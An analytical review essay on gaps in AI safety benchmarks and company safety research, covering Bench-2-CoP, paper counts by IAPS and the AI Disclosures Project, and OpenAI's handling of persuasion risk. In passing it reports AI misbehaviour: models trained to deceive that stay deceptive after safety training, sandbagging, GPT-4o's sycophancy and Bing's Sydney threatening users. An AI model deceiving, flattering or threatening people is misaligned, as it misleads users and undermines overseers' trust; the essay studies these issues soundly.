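The European Union's Code of Practice sets out what developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should do to comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and tendencies, such as making things up, that developers should assess. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this list well-known public benchmarks test.

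The researchers took five benchmarks that large developers cite in their documents and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Of the 194,955 questions in total, 59 per cent came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. On 597 questions that human experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

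The researchers then grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which risk, so they decided this themselves. The table's last column gives the number of questions on the capabilities most specific to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Largest component | Questions on the specific capability |
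|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Making things up (104,640) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment with human intent (813) | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

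The figures for loss of control sum correctly, but they exaggerate how much the benchmarks test it. Of the 844 questions, 813 are under misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues report that these are mostly MMLU questions about ethical theories. A model can describe Kant's ethics correctly and still ignore its user's instructions. The other 31 questions comprise 15 on seeking power or resisting correction, 11 on whether a model knows its own limits and five on acting autonomously. A second table in the paper lists 824 questions under misalignment, which would raise the total to 855 and leave the share at 0.4 per cent.

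The percentages are less exact than they look. A question can have several labels, and the labels for tendencies alone outnumber the questions, so adding up the labels counts some questions more than once. The 115,700 questions from MMLU also appear to include practice material distributed with the test, since the test itself has about 14,000 questions.

The label for using capabilities harmfully is doubtful too. Nearly all the questions with this label come from Humanity's Last Exam, where 1,852 questions have it and exactly the same number have the label for making things up. The model probably gave both labels to the same batch, and it is hard to see why a difficult academic question would test whether an AI system is willing to do harm. The check against human experts could easily have missed such errors, because it included only 30 questions from that exam. At the rate in the full set,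 its sample of 597 would contain only two or three questions on loss of control.

None of these problems explains the zeros. General exams cover chemistry, law and history, and a labelling model is unlikely to have missed a large group of questions on how an AI system might copy itself to another computer. But the choice of benchmarks made zeros likely. Prandi and colleagues left out tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, even though their survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. They also acknowledge that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo run specialised tests for companies, often confidentially.

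They reply that confidential tests are no substitute for public evidence. This is a reasonable complaint about transparency, since outsiders cannot check results they never see. But it does not support their broader claim that there are "no established methods or early warning systems" for detecting these capabilities. Their count shows that a developer could publish high scores on all six benchmarks without giving any evidence about loss of control.

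### Where the gaps have narrowed

By 2026, the modality gap had narrowed for images. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests models that handle both text and images, using 6,802 items across seven tasks, such as answering a question about a picture, editing a photo over several turns and combining several images into one. The paper compares it with six earlier safety tests. Each of those covers one to three of the seven tasks, and together they cover all except combining images.

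The results support testing each modality separately. GPT-5's responses were harmful 6 per cent of the time when it answered written requests with text and 35 per cent of the time when it combined images. Someone who had seen only the text score would have thought the model much safer than it was. However, Lee and colleagues used different harmful targets for the text and image tasks, so some of the difference may come from the requests. Their test also leaves out audio and video, the modalities that had the fewest evaluations in 2023.

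Safety tests in languages other than English have also multiplied. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025 and found noticeable growth from late 2023. The papers' datasets cover 111 languages, most often Chinese, French and Italian.

The figure of 111 overstates the breadth of coverage, because one dataset alone covers 107 languages. It is probably the one that Röttger and colleagues describe as machine-translated from English. Many of the other datasets also use machine translation, which is cheap but keeps the original authors' ideas of what is harmful. A translated question about American racial stereotypes will not show whether a model repeats insults about castes in India. Only about 8 per cent of the datasets include any of the languages with almost no digital text,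 so the tests largely leave out people who speak them.

### When a test measures the wrong thing

Counting tests is a poor guide to whether a risk is being addressed if the tests don't measure what people use them for. Rauh and colleagues trace an example in which a narrow test became a common way to measure a much broader problem. Two datasets from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, tested whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to without assuming that a nurse is a woman or a surgeon a man. They suited that purpose, but developers later adopted them as general tests of social bias in language models. OpenAI then drew on the same idea when it examined its image generator DALL-E 2, and other researchers who built new tests for images also measured bias through gender and occupation.

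Easy ways of filling a gap can cause similar trouble. For example, a researcher can test an AI voice system by transcribing the speech and running an existing text test on the transcript. This would catch a spoken threat, but it would miss sarcasm and the harm done when the system imitates a real person's voice to say something innocent. A reviewer might still see a result for audio and count the gap as closed.

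The figures in *Bench-2-CoP* have the same problem on a much larger scale. More than 88,000 of the questions counted as testing whether models make things up come from MMLU, because the labelling model classified a wrong answer to a factual question as an invention, even though a wrong answer is not necessarily invented. TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods, contributes only 738 questions but tests the tendency far more directly. Prandi and colleagues point this out, and also cite research in which models' scores on safety benchmarks largely reflected their general capability, so a better score may only show that a model is more capable.

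These cases do not refute the original argument, which is about valid measurements, not just any test. But they make it much harder to apply, because a reviewer can count tests quickly but has to study each one to know whether it is valid. Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the evaluations they collected, and they concede that the number of evaluations cannot show whether an area is well covered. An empty cell in their grid is better evidence than a full one, though it shows only that the search found no published test.

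### Harms that a benchmark cannot capture

Some harms depend so much on people and institutions that no set of questions for a model could measure them. A benchmark might show that an AI system drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer. Whether law firms then hire fewer junior lawyers depends on what clients will pay, how much new work appears and what partners decide to do with the time saved. An economist would learn more by following hiring and wages at these firms over several years.

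Rauh and colleagues recommend methods of this kind for closing the context gap, including long-term studies of users, economic indicators and *ethnography*, in which researchers observe people at work. Researchers observing a hospital ward might find that nurses ignore an accurate warning system because it goes off too often, which a test of its accuracy would not show. Other effects are too small to notice in any one conversation. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of many people relying on the same AI system until their ideas become more alike. Each answer might be good, so the loss of variety would show only in a comparison across many people.

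Both reviews count studies like these as evaluations, so their position does not require a benchmark for every risk. But the counts still miss relevant research because they include only studies that have been applied to generative AI. They would leave out decades of research on how earlier automation affected employment, although it may be the best available guide to how AI will affect jobs. Such harms are also hard to score, which may be one reason companies leave them out of their safety policies.

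Developers and regulators can also act on a risk before anyone has measured it. A company that never gives an AI agent access to its bank account has dealt with the danger that the agent will empty it, without needing a test. This works less well when the risk comes with the product's main use. A company can't eliminate the risk of bad medical advice from a health chatbot without removing the service, so the case for a test is much stronger. But even a good test before release can't cover everything patients will ask, so researchers also have to study the chatbot after release.

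## The view that company research leaves gaps others must fill

Developers keep the records of how people use their chatbots and can examine their own models far more closely than outsiders can, so they are best placed to study many risks. But a company may prefer research that improves its products, and it has little reason to publish evidence that a product harms people. Some researchers conclude that governments, charities and universities will have to study the risks that companies do not.

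Two studies counted papers to identify gaps in company research, and they found different ones. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found almost nothing on multi-agent risks, or on models that researchers build to misbehave so they can study the problem. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found little on what happens once the public uses AI, such as manipulation of users or errors in hospitals.

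### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Each paper had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of the companies. It also had to concern *safe AI development*, which they define as developing AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

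Eighty papers qualified. The researchers drew up eleven categories from published research agendas and conversations with experts, and put each paper in the category that fit best.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the answer | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers | 19 | 24% |
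| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual inputs and under attack | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models try to gain resources or influence, and prevent it | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report accurately what they know and how they reason | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Develop new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 | 3% |
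| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon, from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models that misbehave, in order to study them and try out remedies | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 | 0% |

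The top four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, with 39 per cent of the papers, includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Rating gets harder as models produce work that people cannot easily check, so some researchers look for ways to help the raters, such as having two AI systems argue against each other. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the techniques that already work. There may therefore be a gap within the largest category that cannot be seen from its share of the papers.

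Model organisms take their name from biology, where researchers experiment on mice because experiments on people would be too risky. In an AI example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Experiments like this show whether a safety technique works on a problem that researchers know is present, which is hard to learn from a model that may not have the problem.

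The smallest categories depend on very few papers, and the search missed some relevant ones. These included Google DeepMind's tests of how AI agents cooperate, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low. But a few extra papers would not have brought any of these categories near interpretability. The larger shares may reflect the interests of a single company. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than any incentive common to all AI companies.

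### Predicting which gaps companies will fill

A count of past papers doesn't tell a funder where to put money, because companies may be about to start work on a topic they have so far ignored. Delaney and colleagues therefore added a second step. For each category, they asked whether any of three incentives would draw companies in:

- reputation: whether the work impresses customers, the public or potential employees, or prevents an embarrassing failure
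- regulation: whether it helps a company comply with the law
- usefulness: whether it makes the company's products better

This step also partly accounts for companies' unpublished research, since a strong incentive suggests that such work may be under way.

Human feedback does well on all three. It makes chatbots less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at doing what users ask. Robustness clearly helps a company's reputation, as Microsoft found when its Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users.

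Companies have little incentive to study model organisms. News that a company has built a deceptive AI could alarm the public, and the findings might encourage new regulation. They could also hurt the company in court, because a judge may be more likely to find negligence if the company knew how its products could go wrong. Model organisms are also simpler than the company's best models, so studying them does little to improve products.

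Unclear accountability makes it hard to write rules on multi-agent risks. It also weakens companies' incentives to study these risks, since a loss that nobody can trace to one company may not hurt any company's reputation. Safety by design would benefit companies too late, if at all, to give them much reason to study it. It would mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, and no well-researched alternative exists.

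Delaney and colleagues conclude that these three categories may progress slowly without outside help. They expect companies to do somewhat more on the other four categories with little research. Research on honest AI should appeal to companies because a model that invents fewer facts is easier to sell. Unlearning could help them remove one person's data under European privacy law without retraining the whole model. They will have more reason to study power-seeking if their systems start to show it.

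The fourth prediction, about control, is hard to reconcile with the other three. By the study's own account, control research has little publicity value, no regulation requires it, and it makes products more useful only by allowing companies to deploy models they don't fully trust. Multi-agent safety has a clearer commercial use, since customers will want agents that work well together, yet it is on the list of lasting gaps and control is not. A reader asked about this in the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a LessWrong forum post about the study. Delaney and colleagues left control off the list because they found nothing in it that conflicts with companies' interests, and they think companies would adopt it if outsiders showed that it worked. But they don't say how much weight they give each of the three incentives, so another analyst could use the same incentives and produce a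 different list.

The incentive analysis is more convincing on safety evaluations, where companies already publish a fair amount. A company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to design the test doesn't fully solve this, because a firm that wants repeat business may be lenient too, as auditors sometimes are. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists support work on evaluations however much the companies do. This argument doesn't depend on the paper count being right, and it implies that a well-covered topic can still need outside work.

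The study counts only company papers, so it is weaker evidence that outsiders are not already filling the gaps. Two of those papers were on safety by design, but the British government's research agency ARIA was putting £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Ryan Greenblatt, lead author of an AI control paper that the study cites, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that safety research outside the companies looked competitive with research inside them. He also thought counting papers was a poor strategy, and Stein-Perlman similarly complained that a count doesn't measure their quality.

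Delaney and colleagues say funders should not use their study on its own. A funder would also need to know how promising a line of research is, whether it has other benefits, whether it could do harm, and which institutions are suited to it.

### Research on AI in everyday use

Strauss and colleagues distinguish between a model and a product. A company may test a model carefully, but people use it through an app that adds instructions, search results, filters and perhaps advertising. Other businesses build products on the same model and may leave out the safeguards found in the developer's app. Strauss and colleagues say there is little or no published research on how many of these businesses add their own safeguards, or how well those work. They use the term *post-deployment research* for research on what AI systems do once people and businesses use them.

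The researchers took papers from OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They included five companies (the three in the IAPS study plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

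To find the safety and reliability papers, the researchers first kept only those whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "control". This removed about half. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the rest, which removed most of them and left 1,178. They also used the model to assign each remaining paper to one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, privacy and security, ethics and bias, agents, policy, and post-deployment risks.

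Computer science papers can have dozens of authors from several institutions, so the researchers split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. Splitting the credit reduces the count of safety papers from 383 to 255 for the companies and from 795 to 438 for the universities. A figure such as "six papers" is therefore a sum of fractions and could represent a dozen papers with mixed authorship.

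Safety makes up about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with one in eight at the universities, so on these figures companies don't neglect safety as a whole. Their safety work is also very influential, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each cited more for it than any of the six universities. But this influence comes mainly from work on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and testing, most of which takes place before release. If other researchers follow the companies' lead, they will tend to study the same things.

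### The 4 per cent and the 6 per cent

The study's best-known figures come from a separate keyword search, in which Strauss and colleagues checked the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for eight topics that matter once a system is in use. After splitting the credit, they found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, which is 4 per cent of the companies' output and 6 per cent of the universities'. The shares by topic below are calculated from their counts.

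| Topic | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (such as invented facts and coding errors) | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Effects on behaviour (such as persuasion and addiction) | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
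| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, probably because some papers match more than one topic.

Companies devote a much smaller share of their work than universities do to medicine, misinformation and, to a lesser extent, finance. Both devote about the same tiny share to auditing, behaviour and copyright. Companies devote twice as large a share to accuracy, as one would expect from Delaney and colleagues' analysis of incentives, because invented facts make a product worse as well as more dangerous.

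The 4 per cent is a share of all generative AI research, including papers on faster training or better image generation, where hospitals are not relevant. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the team's own summary for general readers, wrongly treats the figure as a share of safety research when it reports that 96 per cent of the companies' "safety" outputs stop before deployment.

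Strauss and colleagues also report what share of the papers on each topic count as safety research, from 18 per cent for finance to 94 per cent for copyright, which allows a rough correction. If these proportions hold for companies and universities alike, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers (12 per cent) deal with the eight topics. The figure for universities is about 19 per cent. Both are still low, but they are around three times the published shares.

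The keywords are a crude way to find post-deployment research. The medical search uses words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would include a paper that only tests a model on old hospital records. It could also miss a study of patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms. The terms for effects on behaviour include "reward hacking", where a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, which often has nothing to do with users.

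Strauss and colleagues' own data also suggest that the search misses relevant work. They used two language models to review the testing and evaluation papers, and the models classified 15 to 35 per cent as dealing substantively with issues after release. The share was about the same for companies and universities. The range is rough because the models left many papers unclassified.

The gap in research on moderation and filtering, the everyday protections around a product, may be even larger than Strauss and colleagues claim. They found only four papers on the subject. Judging by the titles, all four are about moderating what people post or advertise, such as images in Google's adverts. None appears to examine how well filters catch harmful answers from a chatbot.

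### Bias and lawsuits

Strauss and colleagues also report that companies have lost interest in bias, meaning unjustified differences in how a system treats people by race, sex, age or income, and that research on it "now only receives attention from academic researchers". In their view, bias is a statistical problem that shows up in use, but companies increasingly treat it as part of a model's personality, to be fixed in training. For example, a developer can check before release whether a model ranks identical CVs differently, but only employers' records show whether qualified people missed out on jobs because of it.

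In a peer-reviewed version published in IEEE Access, which uses the same papers, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to commercial pressure and concern about existential risk. The count can't separate these causes. It may also exaggerate the decline, because each paper is assigned to only one category. A company paper that tests a model for racial bias could be counted under testing, and one that trains the bias away could be counted under alignment. There is good evidence that companies pay more attention to other subjects, but the claim that only academics still study bias is too strong.

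The researchers point to lawsuits to show that the neglected topics matter. By spring 2025, families were suing Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging that its products were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of infringing copyright, and lawyers had got into trouble for filing court papers with references that an AI had made up. Yet the study found only two company papers on copyright and none on addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

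Lawsuits can help guide research because a plaintiff has to describe a particular harm and produce evidence, so the result depends less on anyone's predictions. They can also reveal a problem before a company chooses to publish anything about it. But a lawsuit is an accusation until a court decides, and the number of cases depends partly on who can afford to sue, as publishers and film studios can, and on who knows they were harmed. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her cannot sue over it. The copyright cases also depend partly on whether the law lets companies train on protected work without permission, which more technical research would not settle.

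Counting papers also doesn't show whether companies apply the research. In April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter them and agree with whatever they said. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, and Anthropic researchers had published papers on it from 2022 onwards. Yet OpenAI admitted, in an account quoted by the AI Disclosures Project, that it had no specific deployment evaluations for sycophancy and that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process.

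The AI Disclosures Project says competition for market share pushed OpenAI to release the update despite conflicting signals from its tests. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by the project, thinks the release was an honest technical mistake. Either way, another paper on sycophancy would probably not have prevented it.

### Why the two studies find different gaps

Delaney and colleagues exclude research on systems already in use, on making models harder to steal, and on using AI to defend computer networks. They say this work may be valuable but falls outside their definition. They also leave out work on smaller-scale harms. For example, they count research on making a model forget how to design a bioweapon, but not research on making it forget a private individual's details. Their study could not have revealed a shortage of research on addictive chatbots, because papers on that subject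 were outside its scope.

Strauss and colleagues also use categories too broad to show some gaps. Their alignment category includes deception and power-seeking, so they would probably count a paper on a deliberately deceptive model together with a large number of papers on making chatbots helpful. Someone who looked only at their eight categories would see a lot of alignment research but couldn't tell that hardly anyone was building model organisms like that deceptive model.

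| Subject of research | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models that researchers build to misbehave | Separate category, one paper | Part of alignment, with no separate count |
| Chatbots that users become dependent on | Excluded | Included, no papers found |
| Unfair treatment by race or sex | Largely excluded | Separate category, mostly university work |
| AI agents interacting with each other | Separate category, no papers | Combined with the safety of single agents, very few company papers |

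The choice of which papers to count can change a percentage even when it doesn't hide a gap. Suppose that a company publishes 100 papers: 30 on faster training, 60 on making models safe before release and 10 on harm to users afterwards. Three analysts could read the papers correctly and still report different results. One who counts every paper will report that 10 per cent concern harm to users, and one who counts only safety papers will report 14 per cent. One who defines safety as work done before release will exclude those 10 papers and have no figure to report.

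Both definitions are reasonable. A funder worried about catastrophes would want separate figures for deception and control, and a regulator handling chatbot complaints would want figures on products in use. But each definition includes a judgement about which harms matter, and readers can easily mistake the result for a finding about company research as a whole.

The finding on AI agents is more reliable than the others because it appears in both studies despite their different scopes. It also fits the earlier counts of federal documents and published risk lists, where multi-agent risks ranked near the bottom. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because Strauss and colleagues reused part of the IAPS collection for Anthropic and OpenAI. A paper that the IAPS team overlooked on those companies' websites may be missing from both.

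### Funding or access to data

Delaney and colleagues recommend putting outside money and effort into topics that companies have little reason to take up, while Strauss and colleagues recommend letting outside researchers see what AI systems do in use.

Funding should work well for research on model organisms, because researchers can build them from small models without a company's permission. It can also pay for much of the early work on multi-agent safety. For example, a university team could buy access to models from several companies and have them negotiate in a simulated market. Learning what agents do when real customers use them to buy and sell is harder, because each company sees only its own side. Rival developers might have to run tests together, and Delaney and colleagues warn that this could create competition law problems.

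The obstacle for post-deployment research, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that companies keep the evidence to themselves. Their proposal is to make companies share three kinds of record on high-risk uses:

- logs of what the system did, with random noise added so that nobody can identify a particular user
- detailed traces of inputs, outputs and the steps between them
- a description of the model's version, training and known limitations

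Academics would get small samples, approved auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. A researcher could use the third record to link a change in behaviour, such as a sudden increase in flattery, to a particular update.

Strauss and colleagues wrote the study for the AI Disclosures Project, which exists to promote this kind of transparency, so their remedy is not surprising. They argue that it would cost companies little because companies already collect such records in standard formats. They haven't tested this, and anonymizing the records is probably harder than formatting them. A conversation about an illness or a divorce can identify someone even without a name, and the detailed traces researchers most need are the hardest to anonymize.

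Companies also fear that the records would become evidence against them in court. Strauss and colleagues would therefore give them some protection from liability for what they disclose. But the researchers themselves use lawsuits as evidence of where harm occurs, and protection that is too broad could stop injured users from suing. They draw a comparison with banks, which must report suspicious transactions and are protected when they do so in good faith. Those reports go to a government agency and are strictly confidential, so the example supports giving records to regulators much better than it supports giving them to academics.

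Lack of data also can't fully explain the gap. Anyone can pay to use a chatbot and check its answers for invented facts, yet universities devote a smaller share of their papers to accuracy than companies do. Academics may find such checks too routine to publish, or may think the companies have the problem under control, but Strauss and colleagues did not ask them.

Some questions require both company records and funding. To find out whether companion chatbots make lonely teenagers lonelier, a researcher would need company records showing how long the teenagers talk to the chatbot and what it says to them. The researcher would also need money to follow the same teenagers for a year or more, because a teenager who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

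## The view that organisations leave out risks that are hard to measure or costly

Companies publish little about how AI systems manipulate people, but they have known about the danger for years. OpenAI put persuasion on its public list of potentially catastrophic risks in 2023 and took it off in 2025. Some researchers think many coverage gaps arise in a similar way. On this view, organisations know about most of the catalogued risks, choose which to work on, and tend to leave out those that are hard to measure or expensive to deal with. A count of gaps shows only the results of these choices, so researchers also need to study how organisations make them.

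This idea is much older than the current AI companies. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that no society can attend to every danger, so each selects some to worry about, based on its values and institutions as well as the size of the dangers. In 2010, the sociologist Scott Frickel and colleagues used the term *undone science* for research that civil society groups consider worthwhile but that nobody funds or finishes, and they traced it to who has the power to set research agendas. If every society has to select, an omission is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Frickel's theory implies more blame, because someone usually wanted the missing research and could not get it.

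### Orphan risks and the four filters

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technology at Arizona State University, applies this view to AI companies in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). He compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. The companies wrote some of these voluntarily and others because the law required them. Maynard uses the term *safety differential* for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. Because the documents are dated and archived, he can also see when a company added or dropped a risk.

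Maynard finds that sudden, quantifiable dangers appear in both kinds of document. Companies also describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law makes them, but most leave it out of the frameworks they choose to write. Such a risk can become an *orphan risk*, a known risk that no organisation takes charge of. He identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to survive in a company's own framework. In ordinary terms, they are:

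- measurability: whether the company can test for the risk
- severity: whether the harm would be great enough
- auditability: whether someone could check what the company has done about it
- competitive cost: how far dealing with it would set the company back against its rivals

The risk that a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent easily passes all four filters. Experts can test whether the instructions are useful, the possible death toll is high, an auditor can inspect the test results, and few customers will miss the answers if the company blocks them. Growing emotional dependence among users could fail all four. It develops over months and affects each user differently, an auditor would have no single record to inspect, and the company may earn more from dependent users.

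Maynard released his paper as a preprint, without waiting for peer review. He spent two days directing Anthropic's model Fable 5 through several drafts, then three days rewriting the result without its help. Anthropic is one of the four companies he compares. These are reasons to check his claims against the original documents, which is possible for his main example because OpenAI has published all of them.

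### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for tracking four catastrophic risks from its models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. Each risk had a four-level scale. For persuasion, a model was at the low level if its writing was about as convincing as a low-quality article, and at the medium level if it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. At the high level, a model matched a "country-wide change agent", and at the critical level, it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

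OpenAI said it would release a model only if it scored medium or below on these levels once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one that reached critical. It described critical persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". It had also tried to find the smallest set of warning signs that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and included persuasion in it.

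Sixteen months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A risk now has to meet five criteria to be tracked. It must be plausible, measurable and severe, it must be something people could not have brought about with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and referred to this definition of severe harm.

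OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, listed other ways of handling the risk: the Model Spec (its guidelines on how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. By then, OpenAI's recent models had reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and the next level on the old scale would have blocked a release.

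The subject returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework covers four risks, one of which is *harmful manipulation*, including influence operations and election interference.

| Date of OpenAI's document | Place of persuasion or manipulation | Published levels | Consequence of a high level |
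|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | One of four tracked risks | Four | No release at high, no further development at critical |
| April 2025 | Outside the framework | None | None under the framework |
| May 2026 | One of four systemic risks | None | A general rule against unacceptable risk, with no level set for manipulation |

Maynard's dates are right, but the table shows that OpenAI's coverage of the risk was much weaker when it returned. The 2026 document describes three tiers for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. OpenAI plans to use the tiers to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so it has no such guide for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory because the area is so new, although it had published a four-level scale for much the same risk in 2023. Maynard acknowledges that the approach is less developed, but he describes the risk as "named, owned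 and reported on". The law has led OpenAI to name the risk again, but readers can't yet tell what score would make it hold back a model.

There is good evidence for Maynard's conclusion that OpenAI included manipulation because of the law, since OpenAI itself presents the document as a response to legal requirements. Maynard also argues that little suggests the danger suddenly increased over the intervening year, though this is debatable because the models kept improving. OpenAI does not say which of the two laws led it to include manipulation. The EU was probably the more important influence, because OpenAI's four categories are the same as the four systemic risks in the EU's code, which Prandi and colleagues used to sort exam questions. Persuasion is still missing from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it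 announced the document.

### Whether the filters explain the change

OpenAI gave severity as its reason, but it did not explain why something it had called a weapon for controlling nation-states could not seriously harm thousands of people. One possible explanation is that the harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. A stolen election might kill nobody and have no agreed dollar value, yet many people would consider it a catastrophe. In that case, the severity threshold also excludes harms that nobody can quantify.

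Maynard would avoid this by defining risk as a threat to value, so that losing trust in elections counts as a harm in its own right. But nearly everything threatens something that somebody values, so a company that adopted his definition would still need a way to decide which threats to deal with first.

Difficulty of measurement probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could test the lower levels of the old persuasion scale by showing people articles by a model and by journalists and seeing which changed more minds, but they couldn't run an experiment to find out whether a model matches a country-wide change agent. However, OpenAI kept other risks that are just as hard to test. It says it can't fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information, and it moved them to a new set of *research categories*, for dangers that don't meet the five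 criteria but deserve more work. It also put *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, in this set, but not persuasion.

The evidence that companies leave out risks because addressing them would hurt their competitiveness is circumstantial. A high score for persuasion would have stopped OpenAI from selling a model, and the ability to write convincingly is hard to separate from what customers pay for. OpenAI does not mention this as a reason for leaving persuasion out. Competition can affect how well a company protects against the risks it does list. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with less protection. OpenAI has one, though it promises to use it only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, to announce the change, and to remain more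 protective than the rival. These provisions don't show that competition influences which risks a company lists.

Auditability is even harder to assess in this case. Outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI does about persuasion today because the company publishes no thresholds for that risk. But they could have checked its scores under the old scale, so the difficulty of checking looks more like a result of the removal than a reason for it.

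Google DeepMind's framework is a partial counterexample. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, eight months before OpenAI's compliance document. The threshold applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm is a likely result. Google DeepMind therefore thinks that manipulation can be severe enough for such a framework, and that the company can at least begin to measure it. The company credits its own research for the addition. It may also have had the EU's code in mind, since most of OpenAI's major rivals have signed it. If so, the example would support Maynard's view that regulation extends the list.

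A further weakness is that Maynard derived the filters from the same documents he uses them to explain. With four overlapping filters, one can find a reason for almost any omission after the fact. Companies outside his sample would be a fairer test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of concentrating only on catastrophes, so a severity filter clearly doesn't work in the same way everywhere. Both companies have different businesses from the four that Maynard studied, and this may matter more than anything about the risks themselves.

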